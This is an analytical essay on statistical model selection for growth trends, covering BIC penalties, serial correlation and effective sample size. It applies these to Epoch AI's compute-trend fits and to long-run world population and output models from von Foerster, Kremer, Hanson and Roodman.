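Epoch's BIC differences and chi-squared tests together imply that it counted three extra parameters for the kink and four for the discontinuity, although the formulas have only two and three. In effect, Epoch counted each break date as two parameters, which is the right penalty for the date of a jump but a high one for the date of a kink. The next table shows the difference between each curve's BIC and the simple exponential's under other parameter weights. The frontier figures use a sample size of about 91, which is also inferred from the published tests.

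| Weight on the break date | Kink, notable | Discontinuity, notable | Kink, frontier | Discontinuity, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +3.7 | −42.4 | −48.7 |
| 2 (as published) | +6.2 | +9.5 | −37.9 | −44.2 |
| 3 | +12.0 | +15.3 | −33.4 | −39.7 |

The evidence for a slowdown at the frontier holds under any of these weights. For notable models, the evidence against a kink ranges from negligible to very strong depending on the weight, a choice few readers would notice.

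For frontier models, the hyperbola's BIC was 36.7 higher than the exponential's, which would mean odds of nearly 100 million to one against it. But a hyperbola can match an exponential as closely as one likes, so a complete search would find one whose RSS is not noticeably larger. Its BIC should then be higher by at most the penalty for one extra parameter, which is 4.5 for 91 models. Epoch's fitted hyperbola had an RSS about 40% larger than the exponential's, so either a limit on the parameters or a search that stopped too early must have kept it from the best fit. A hyperbola is still a poor description of a trend that slowed down, but the odds against it relative to the exponential should be about 10 to one.

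### Two outliers

Epoch AI preferred to leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017. Most of their training compute went into simulating games, which makes them unlike most modern AI models. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

The two models also change which curve is best. The discontinuity has the lowest BIC when they are included in the fit, but the kink has the lowest by a small margin when they are left out. The kinked curve's growth rate after 2018 is 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without. Over five years, those rates multiply compute by about 410 and 1,260, a difference of a factor of three. Many forecasters would expect the choice of parameter penalty to change the projection by less than that.

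AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero may not have been real outliers. In a later list of notable models, with data up to September 2025, Epoch AI puts them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, respectively. It puts GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹, more than ten times either figure.

### When BIC and cross-validation disagree

For Google DeepMind's top models, BIC favoured a discontinuity over the simple exponential by 33.7, but its cross-validation error was 9% higher, so Epoch AI kept the simple exponential. The published tests imply a sample of about 57 models, for which the discontinuity cut the RSS by more than half. The discontinuity fit the data much better but predicted left-out models no better, so it had probably adapted to a few unusual points.

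Cross-validation does not show that the break is false, though. The 90% bootstrap ranges for the two errors were 0.75 to 1.86 and 0.71 to 1.81, so the 9% difference could easily be chance. Keeping the exponential was a cautious choice, and DeepMind's growth may still have changed in 2018. Even the direction of any change is uncertain, because Epoch found that it depended on the details of the model.

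### Does resampling favour complex curves?

In Epoch's bootstrap samples for notable models, the simple exponential lost to the discontinuity 46% of the time, to the kink 42% and to the hyperbola 24%. Bootstrap samples are biased towards complex curves, so these percentages are not even rough probabilities that growth has changed.

One sign of this is that the discontinuity's BIC was 9.5 above the exponential's in the original data, which is outside the 90% bootstrap range of 13.1 below to 9.0 above.

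This happens because resampling adds random variation to the variation already in the data. On average, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original observations and repeats others. BIC still counts all n observations as independent, so a chance cluster that appears several times looks like strong evidence. A useless parameter whose estimate is z standard errors from zero in the original data lowers −2·ln L by z², which averages 1. In a bootstrap sample, the estimate varies around z instead of around zero, so the average reduction is z² + 1, which averages 2 across original data sets. With 333 observations, BIC would select this parameter in about 1.6% of original data sets but in about 9% of bootstrap samples. A curve with a break gains more because the break date can be fitted to whichever points happen to be repeated.

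The bias is too small to explain the frontier result, where both curves with a break won by wide margins in every bootstrap sample. It could explain much of the 42% and 46% for notable models. Simulating from the fitted exponential avoids the problem because each artificial series has n new errors and no repeated points.

### The trend since 2024

Later data have not changed the results much. Using 428 notable models up to September 2025, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.7-fold a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2), compared with 4.1-fold (3.7 to 4.6) in the 2024 study. The increase might hint at acceleration, but the intervals overlap, and Epoch has also revised and added estimates for older models. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch finds growth of 4.2-fold a year, the same as the 2024 kinked curve without the AlphaGo models, and starting a year earlier or later makes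 little difference. In these updates, Epoch fits a single exponential without testing it against other curves. For notable models, it still cites the 2024 comparison to justify that choice.

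## Dependent errors and the true number of observations

For least-squares fits, BIC is n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n. The first term multiplies ln(RSS/n) by n, while the penalty grows only with ln n. If some observations carry little new information, counting them in full exaggerates the evidence for the curve that fits more closely, which among nested models is the more flexible one.

Suppose an analyst enters every observation in the invented example twice. Each curve's RSS doubles and RSS/n stays the same, but BIC now favours the hyperbolic curve, even though the duplicates add no information about growth.

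| Copies of each observation | n | Change in n·ln(RSS/n) | Penalty for the extra parameter | Hyperbolic BIC minus exponential BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −2.53 | 3.18 | +0.65 |
| 2 | 48 | −5.06 | 3.87 | −1.19 |
| 4 | 96 | −10.11 | 4.56 | −5.55 |
| 10 | 240 | −25.29 | 5.48 | −19.81 |

Serial correlation, which is dependence between errors close in time, has a similar effect. After a famine or a boom, output may stay above or below its trend for years, so neighbouring observations share much of the same error. *Toolkit 11 Serial Correlation* points out that every series with a trend is correlated with its own past, but only correlation in the residuals causes problems.

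### Effective sample size

The simplest kind of serial correlation is a first-order process:

u_t = ρ·u_(t−1) + e_t

Here u_t is the deviation from the true curve at time t, e_t is a new independent shock, and ρ is the share of the previous deviation that persists. Deviations k periods apart have a correlation of ρ^k. With ρ = 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 at one period, 0.33 at five and 0.11 at ten.

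The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it from the variance of a mean. For n independent observations with variance σ², that variance is σ²/n. Correlation between the observations adds a term for each distance between them:

variance of the mean ≈ (σ²/n)·(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n)·(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

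Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, 54 observations count as 54 × 0.2/1.8, or 6, independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses the same formula to make data sets comparable, treating 18,000 points at ρ = 0.8 as equivalent to 3,000 at ρ = 0.2.

Suppose an exponential leaves an RSS of 1.00 on 54 observations and a hyperbolic curve leaves 0.80. With n = 54, BIC favours the hyperbolic curve by 8.1, which counts as strong evidence. With n = 6 in both terms, it favours the exponential by 0.5. Using 6 in the penalty but 54 in the first term would make matters worse, because the smaller penalty would increase the hyperbolic curve's lead to 10.3.

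Replacing n in this way is only a rough check, because the formula for n_eff is exact only for estimating the mean of a long series. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) gives a version for finite samples, which weights the correlation at each lag by the share of observations that have a partner at that lag. Other quantities have different effective sample sizes, as the next table shows for 54 observations with ρ = 0.8.

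| Quantity to estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Mean, long-series formula | 6.0 |
| Mean, finite-sample formula | 6.5 |
| Slope of a straight-line trend | 7.9 |
| Variance of the errors | About 12 |

The analyst must also estimate ρ. With 54 observations, an estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.96. The effective sample size could be anywhere from 1 to 12.

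The formula also assumes that the errors have a stable variance. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), which applies the formula to measurements of conversations with language models, warns that cumulative measures can behave more like random walks, whose variance grows over time. For those measures, a small n is not the only problem.

### Trends and random walks

A series can grow at a steady average rate in two quite different ways. In the first, it fluctuates around a fixed trend. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression IV Spurious Regression* defines such a trend-stationary series as the sum of a deterministic trend and a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change over time. In logs, with a first-order process for the deviations,

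ln y_t = a + bt + u_t, with ρ below 1

In the second, each value starts from the last one:

ln y_t = ln y_(t−1) + b + e_t

This is a random walk with drift, in which shocks are permanent. Suppose a plague kills a tenth of a population. If the population returns to a fixed trend with ρ = 0.8 per decade, about a third of the shortfall remains after fifty years. In a random walk, the whole shortfall remains, and later growth starts from the lower level.

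A random walk with drift also forecasts differently from a fitted trend line. Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that its long-run forecast looks like a trend line that always starts from the latest value. A fitted trend line is anchored at the centre of the data, so it moves little when a new observation arrives.

Measuring a random walk more often barely helps to estimate its drift. The average change per period is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of periods, so a century of annual data gives the same estimate as its first and last values alone.

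Fitting a straight line to a random walk can produce a trend where there is none. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang reported in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that R² is about 0.44 for walks without drift, however long the series is. They also found that standard tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend, and that a common correction for first-order correlation only partly removed the bias. R² can be much higher for walks with drift. For example, it is around 0.95 for 100 observations of a random walk with 2% average growth and 5% shocks.

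The residuals are also misleading. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that a random walk with its fitted line removed appears to have a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the record. Such a slow wave can easily resemble acceleration. If the series happens to lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, a superexponential curve will fit much better than an exponential.

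If the logs of a series follow a long random walk with drift, adding a useless t² term to the linear trend lowers the expected RSS by 36%. With 24 independent errors, the average reduction would be 4.5%. A 36% reduction makes the quadratic beat the exponential by 7 BIC points with 24 observations and by 20 with 54. The percentage does not fall as the record gets longer, so more data make the false evidence stronger. The false curve is equally likely to bend upwards or downwards.

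Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, found the same problem in regressions of one random walk on another. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated walks, each with 50 observations. The usual 5% test showed a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. To keep false positives to 5%, an analyst would have needed a t-statistic threshold of about 11 instead of 2. With five unrelated walks as predictors, the test showed a significant relationship in 96% of cases, and adjusted R² averaged 0.59.

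The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in a short series, because a ρ of 0.9 looks much like a ρ of 1. Göktaş (2026), in *Comparison of Model Selection Criteria for Models Including Trend and Seasonal Components*, simulated 17 kinds of series, some with fixed trends and some with random ones. The information criteria generally identified the right kind less often in smaller samples. The smallest samples had 60 observations, which is more than many historical series have.

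### Why the errors need a description

David Roodman argues that people who debate long-run growth often leave out half of the model. They write

y = f(t) + e

and discuss only f, the curve. But without a description of e, every f fits. An S-curve fits, and so does the outline of a city's skyline, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. Saying that one model fits better than another has a definite meaning only once each model assigns probabilities to its errors.

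A wrong curve will usually violate the standard assumption that the errors are independent and have mean zero. In Roodman's example, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 is fitted to a population that keeps growing, so every residual after 1950 is positive. Checking for serial correlation can therefore reveal that the curve has the wrong shape.

An exponential fitted to accelerating growth leaves positive residuals at the start, negative ones in the middle and positive ones at the end. That is three runs of the same sign. If 24 residuals had independent signs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of three runs or fewer would be about 1 in 30,000. (Residuals from a fitted line are not quite independent, so this is approximate.)

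Long runs of residuals with the same sign can also occur when the curve is right but shocks persist, as when a century of war is followed by a century of peace, so they do not prove acceleration. The analyst has to consider both explanations, because a flexible curve can fit persistent shocks as if they were changes in the trend, and a model with persistent shocks can treat a real change in the trend as a series of shocks.

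### Modelling the dependence

The first step is to plot the residuals in date order and look for runs. The Durbin–Watson statistic summarises the correlation between neighbours:

d = Σ(residual_t − residual_(t−1))² / Σ(residual_t)²

The Durbin–Watson statistic, d, is roughly 2·(1 − r), where r is the correlation between adjacent residuals. Independent errors give a value near 2, and a random walk gives a value near 0. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, d averaged 0.32. They concluded that a regression with strongly correlated residuals is misspecified, whatever its R². In *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, Phillips and Durlauf (1988) also concluded, from a mathematical analysis, that standard F-tests discriminate poorly between a fixed trend and a random walk, but that the Durbin–Watson statistic is a useful guide.

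A value of r near zero is weaker evidence of independent errors when the series is short. With 24 observations, r has a standard error of about 0.2, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected.

If the residuals are correlated, the next step is to include the correlation in the likelihood. The following procedure applies to evenly spaced data with first-order errors.

1. Choose trial values for ρ and the curve's parameters, and calculate each deviation u_t from the curve.
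2. Calculate the unpredictable part of each deviation after the first, e_t = u_t − ρ·u_(t−1).
3. Add up S = (1 − ρ²)·u₁² + Σe_t². The first deviation has a separate term because it has no predecessor.
4. Adjust ρ and the curve's parameters together until n·ln(S/n) − ln(1 − ρ²) is as small as possible.
5. Add k·ln n, counting ρ as one of the k parameters.
6. Repeat for every candidate curve and compare the totals.

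Modeling the dependence allows the exponential to explain a long run of positive residuals as one shock that faded slowly. The n in the first term should remain the actual number of observations, because the likelihood already accounts for the dependence and reducing n would correct for it twice. If the dates are unevenly spaced, the correlation across a gap of d years is ρ^d, where ρ is the correlation across one year, and the variance of each e_t also depends on the gap.

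The method becomes unreliable when ρ is close to 1, which is where Nelson and Kang found that correcting for correlation helped only partly. An alternative is to model growth rates instead of levels. In a random walk with drift, the changes in ln y are independent, so ordinary least squares and BIC work again. The question becomes whether the growth rate is constant or rises with the level:

growth rate = s + error, or growth rate = s·y^B + error

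When Granger and Newbold regressed the changes in one random walk on the changes in another, instead of using levels, the share of regressions showing a false relationship at the 5% significance level fell from 76% to 8%. They also describe a regression of UK consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure, where adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes.

They recommended fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, but acknowledged that no rule suits every series. Growth rates also have a weakness, because an error in one level distorts the growth rates on either side of it in opposite directions. If a population estimate is 10% too high and the neighbouring estimates are a century away on either side, growth looks about 0.1 percentage points a year too fast before it and too slow after it. A population that doubles in a thousand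 years grows by only 0.07% a year, so a single bad estimate can cause an error larger than the true growth rate.

### Shocks that change later growth

Growth-rate regressions have another inconsistency when growth depends on the level. In his 1993 study of world population, the economist Michael Kremer regressed the growth rate between observations on the population at the start of each interval. Roodman objects that the meaning of such a model changes with the length of the interval.

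Suppose B = 1, so that the growth rate is proportional to the level of output, and output grows by 5% in an ordinary five-year period. If a lucky shock raises output by an extra 10%, growth in the next five years will be about 5.8% instead of about 5.3%. A model of ten-year growth that adds one random error to a fixed prediction omits this feedback, so it will tend to understate the chance of extreme outcomes.

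Roodman's solution is a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random shock at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the hyperbolic growth equation with an extra term, δY, for steady depreciation or appreciation. In the second part, dW is an infinitesimal step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The equation gives a probability distribution for output at any later date, so we can calculate the likelihood of each observation from the previous one, however long the gap.

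In simulations of this process with 36 observations per history, maximum likelihood estimated B with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. Maximum likelihood had an advantage in this comparison because it assumed the exact process that generated the data. Real history may not follow that process, and Roodman chose the form of the random term partly so that the distribution could be calculated.

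Such a model can still be tested. For each observation, the analyst finds what share of the predicted distribution lies below the actual value. If the model is right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another. Roodman's fits that used annual data after 1950 failed both checks, possibly because output returns towards a trend over a few years, whereas the equation predicts future output from the current level alone. With one observation per decade after 1950, the shares passed the test for evenness but still showed episodic patterns. Roodman warns that they may have passed only because the smaller sample weakened the test.

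### Which n belongs in the penalty

Even when the likelihood accounts for dependence, the BIC penalty still requires a value of n. Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi (2014), in *The Effective Sample Size*, point out that n is well defined for independent single observations but not in general. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021) reports that, for repeated measurements of the same subjects, some software packages set n to the total number of measurements and others to the number of subjects. For fifty annual observations of each of thirty countries, the penalty per parameter would be ln 1,500 = 7.3 under the first convention and ln 30 = 3.4 under the second.

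For the mean of correlated observations with equal variances, Berger and colleagues' definition adds up all the entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix. With first-order correlation, the sum is

[n·(1 − ρ) + 2ρ]/(1 + ρ)

For 54 observations with ρ = 0.8, this formula gives 6.9, close to the simpler formula's 6. As ρ approaches 1, the result approaches 1 instead of 0, as it should, because perfectly correlated observations together carry as much information as one observation.

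Different parameters can need different values of n, even when the errors are independent. *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)* (Bayarri, Berger and colleagues, 2017) discusses a counterexample to BIC from the statistician David Findley. The i-th observation is θ/√i plus an independent error with variance 1, so later observations contain less information about θ. The total information grows only like ln n, but BIC's penalty is set as if all n observations were equally informative. If θ is between 0 and 1, BIC will eventually choose the wrong model, θ = 0, and more data will not correct that choice.

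Their alternative sets the penalty for each parameter at ln(1 + n_i), where n_i is that parameter's effective sample size, and adds a term for the prior. When a quadratic in logs is fitted to 24 evenly spaced, independent observations, the t² term has an effective sample size of about 6, because the three observations at each end of the record contain more than half of the information about curvature. The penalty for that term falls from 3.2 under BIC to 2.0, but in a case like the invented example the prior term adds back about 1.0. The total is then close to BIC's, so the effective sample size matters less here than correcting the likelihood.

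### Defects in historical data

No formula for n can supply information that is missing from the data. Many figures for early population and output are guesses, and some are calculated from other figures in the same table.

Estimates of world population before modern censuses rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman, but their authors have often copied or adjusted earlier estimates. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Berger (2012), in *Lecture 7*, gives the effective sample size of n observations that all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

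n/[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

If the errors in ten published estimates for the same year had a correlation of 0.8, the ten would give only as much information as 1.2 independent estimates.

The oldest figures often come from multiplying a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated about one million people for 300,000 BCE by multiplying 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in a later estimate of this kind, published in 1984. Its density and area imply 9.65 million people, but the stated total is 0.5 million.

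Estimates of early output depend even more on assumptions. Roodman uses Maddison's figures for income per person where they exist and a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. He fills the gaps between available dates before 1500 by assuming that the log of income per person changed in proportion to the log of population. Output in those gaps is therefore largely calculated from population, so fitting a curve to both series does not test it twice independently. The assumption can even produce a fall in income where there was probably a rise. Historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but the constructed world average falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

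The economist Brad DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His estimates of income per person rise from $404 in year 1 to $494 in year 1000, while Maddison's later estimates fall from $467 to $453. A trend model fitted to either series will partly reproduce the assumptions used to construct that series.

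Interpolated values inflate n much as copied observations do. HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, interpolates between older population estimates, so Roodman does not use its population figures.

HYDE's uncertainty ranges are more useful. They run from ±1% in 2000 to ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE. Roodman converts a range of ±h into a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), which gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. Weights allow for large independent errors but not for a shared bias. If every ancient estimate is too low, growth since then will look too fast, even if each one has little weight. Roodman also refitted the model with all the estimates raised together, and again with all of them lowered, with the largest changes to the most uncertain ones.

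## World population and output since prehistory

Estimates of world population and output are the longest series used to compare exponential and superexponential growth, and among the least reliable. Researchers have derived singularity dates of 2004, 2026 and 2047 from these estimates, and still disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

### The singularity of November 2026

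In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The exponent is 1/B, so B was 1.01 and the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

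Roodman summarises their argument against exponential growth. If two populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1% a year, even if they never meet. Exponential growth therefore requires no contact between people. But people compete for resources and copy one another's innovations, so their number should affect the growth rate.

The exact day, 13 November 2026, was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

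The table below compares the curve with the population estimates that Roodman uses. Each growth rate is the annual average from that row's date to the next date in the table.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Population (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
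| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.87 | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 | | |

The equation's growth rate matched the actual rate in the 1970s but was too high by the 1980s, when the curve required growth of 2.4% a year and the population grew by only 1.7%. The historian Alan MacEachern dated the failure later, telling Gibbs that the equation was relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. But the curve had been about 10% too low for much of that time, and 1993 is when it crossed the actual population before rising far above it.

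The curve failed because birth rates fell, from a worldwide average of 4.97 children per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Cohen concluded that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. When the date passed, the population was a little over 8 billion, and Gibbs reported that many countries were more worried about low birth rates than about overcrowding.

Despite this failure, growth may still have been hyperbolic for part of the period. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and then growth gradually accelerated. It became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. By this account, growth was hyperbolic for less than three of the past 120 centuries.

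### Kremer's regression

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted population as a function of date, whereas Kremer's 1993 study regressed population growth on population. If a plague permanently sets population back, a curve fitted to dates misses every later observation, but Kremer's regression predicts later growth from the reduced population.

Kremer's population series went back a million years. Since no output series of that length existed, Kremer assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, so that extra output supported more people instead of making people richer. A larger population then produced more ideas, which raised output again.

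With data up to 1960, just before the fertility decline, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. That is about eleven standard errors above zero, the value B would have if growth were exponential. Kremer also checked whether the errors were independent and identically distributed, which Roodman found no earlier study of long-run growth had done.

The standard error still understates the uncertainty because it does not account for the choice of model, starting date or final date. When Roodman fitted the diffusion model to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B was 0.558, with a standard error of 0.068. This is less than half of Kremer's estimate, a much larger difference than either standard error would suggest.

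### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson replaced the hyperbola with a sequence of exponentials, or growth modes. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits him as the first to study economic output instead of population over such a long period. Hanson's data are 54 estimates of output that start two million years ago and come mainly from Brad DeLong. He fitted three curves to them by least squares in logs.

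| Curve | Curve parameters | Average error | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 3 | 10% | Shrink to zero in 2004 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 8 | 1.8% | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years |
| Three exponentials with adjustable transitions | 8 | 1.7% | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years |

Hanson labels the three modes in the last row hunting, farming and industry. In the sum of four exponentials, the mode with a 58-year doubling time has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thought it only smoothed the transition from farming to industry, since a sum of three fitted visibly worse.

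The preferred version therefore makes the smoothness adjustable. Two modes x and y combine as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. The transition is more abrupt when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry.

These values imply that the transition to industry takes far more of the new mode's doubling times than the transition to farming did. The growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the newer mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). For farming, this weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three of farming's doubling times. For industry, the same rise takes about 430 years, from roughly 1805 to 2235, or 68 of industry's doubling times. The estimate of 6.3 years for industry's doubling time therefore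 depends on the second half of this transition, which is still in the future.

The two versions with exponentials have the same number of parameters, so their BIC penalties cancel. The version with adjustable transitions has a total squared log error 8.5% smaller, which gives a BIC difference of

54·ln(0.915) = −4.8

and a Bayes factor of about 11 in its favour. That would be positive evidence if the 54 errors were independent. But Hanson reports that the main errors are fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, and neighbouring estimates are often only a century apart. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.8, the 54 points are worth about six. The difference is then 6·ln(0.915) = −0.5, and the Bayes factor is 1.3, so the data hardly favour either version.

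The comparison with the hyperbola depends on what Hanson means by average error. The 1.8% can hardly be a typical gap between the curve and the data. Estimates of world population are the same for 200 and 500 CE, but an exponential that doubles every 860 years rises by 27% over those 300 years, so it must miss at least one of the estimates by more than 10%. The percentages may be mean squared errors in log units, which would make the typical gap about 0.13 log units for the four exponentials and 0.32 for the hyperbola.

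On that reading, with five extra parameters, the four exponentials have a BIC lower than the hyperbola's by

54·ln(0.10/0.018) − 5·ln 54 = 93 − 20 = 73

With six effective observations, the lead shrinks to 1.3. If the percentages are instead typical gaps, the lead is 165 with 54 observations and 12 with six. The calculations with six are unreliable, because six independent observations cannot determine eight curve parameters. But they show that the exponentials' apparently overwhelming lead depends on treating the 54 errors as independent.

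An adjustment in Hanson's data also favours sudden modes. He used DeLong's preferred series, which includes an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this out because quality and variety also improved in many places before 1800. Confining the adjustment to two centuries makes the industrial acceleration look sharper than it was.

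Hanson also asked when a new mode might arrive and how fast it would be. If the next jump in the growth rate is as large as one of the previous three, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. One of those three jumps is from the growth of animal brains to that of human hunting, so only two are economic transitions. These figures and the BIC calculations come from the May 2000 version of the paper. Roodman reports that the revised version from December 2000 predicts a doubling time of days.

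### Roodman's diffusion model

Hanson's two models and the hyperbola treat history as a fixed path plus errors. In Roodman's model, which dates from 2020 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, shocks alter the path itself.

Without shocks, y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date. With shocks, x = Y^(−B) follows a noisy version of that line:

dx = (bx + c)·dt + √(2ax)·dW

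Here c is a steady downward drift, b reflects depreciation, a sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a small random step. In Roodman's preferred fit, x was 0.00206 in 2019 and falling by about 0.000072 a year. At that rate, x would reach zero in about 28 years, which gives the median explosion year of 2047.

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. Standard errors are in brackets.

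| First observation | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version because language may have changed the growth process before 10,000 BCE, and because annual data may include short booms and slumps that bias B downwards. Both reasons are sensible, but the four dates span 32 years, so the standard error of eight years on the preferred date understates the uncertainty.

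Within this model, the evidence against a single exponential is very strong. Removing the superexponential term lowers twice the log-likelihood by 61.7 in the preferred sample of 35 observations. After subtracting the penalty for one parameter, the BIC difference is 58.

The next table compares actual growth in each period with the rate that Roodman's preferred estimates imply, given output at the start of the period.

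| Period | Actual annual growth | Growth implied at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 2018–2019 | 2.9% | 7.0% |

(The implied rate rises within each period as output grows, so the comparison is rough for the longest ones.)

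The model predicts too much growth in the first millennium, too little during industrialisation and too much now. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, the predicted probability of output as high as that of 1820 was about 0.1. One error of that size would be weak evidence against the model, but growth then stayed high for a century and has repeatedly fallen below the model's predictions since 1960. A test for serial correlation in these prediction errors gives a p-value of 0.007, so shocks in the model do not fully account for these periods of high and low growth.

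The mismatch in 2019 matters most for the forecast. The model predicts future growth from the current level of output alone, so it starts from a growth rate of about 7% despite the slowdown. On a hyperbolic curve without shocks, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate). With B at 0.552 and growth at the actual 2.9%, that is 62 years, which moves the singularity from 2047 to about 2081.

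### The probability of no explosion

Roodman's preferred fit, started from 2019 output, gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. The probability is so small because, in the equation for x, the downward drift stays roughly constant while the shocks shrink with x, so a path already close to zero almost always reaches zero.

The figure depends on the equation being right and holding forever, and even then it is very imprecise. Its standard error is about 50 times the estimate, and the other three samples give probabilities from about 10⁻¹⁵³ to 10⁻⁴³. The model can avoid an explosion only if depreciation overcomes growth, and in the preferred fit the estimated depreciation rate is indistinguishable from zero.

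Someone who doubts the equation should use

P(no explosion) = P(model right)·10⁻⁶⁹ + P(model wrong)·P(no explosion if wrong)

If there is a 20% chance that some limit missing from the model will prevent an explosion, then the probability of no explosion is at least 20%, whatever the model itself estimates. Roodman names several things the model omits, including the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. In a related simulation, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, and output began to explode and then collapsed to zero.

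The model's estimates for the past are similarly fragile. Starting from output in 1 million BCE, the fit to the full annual sample gives a 98% chance that growth never takes off, while the preferred fit, starting from 10,000 BCE, makes takeoff almost certain. Roodman suggests that the first result means either that humanity was very lucky or that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

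### Garfinkel's challenge

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel found very little support for this claim. The evidence seemed at least as consistent with a single transition from slow to fast growth around the Industrial Revolution.

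Roodman's BIC difference of 58 does not answer this, because it compares the hyperbola with a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, which both sides reject.

Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. A growth rate proportional to the level means B = 1, but any B above zero produces a singularity. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for B. This range excludes 1 and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, but it also includes zero.

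Roodman is right, but the date of the singularity still depends on the size of B. With growth at 3% a year, the singularity is 33 years away if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1. We therefore learn little about this century from evidence that shows only that B is positive.

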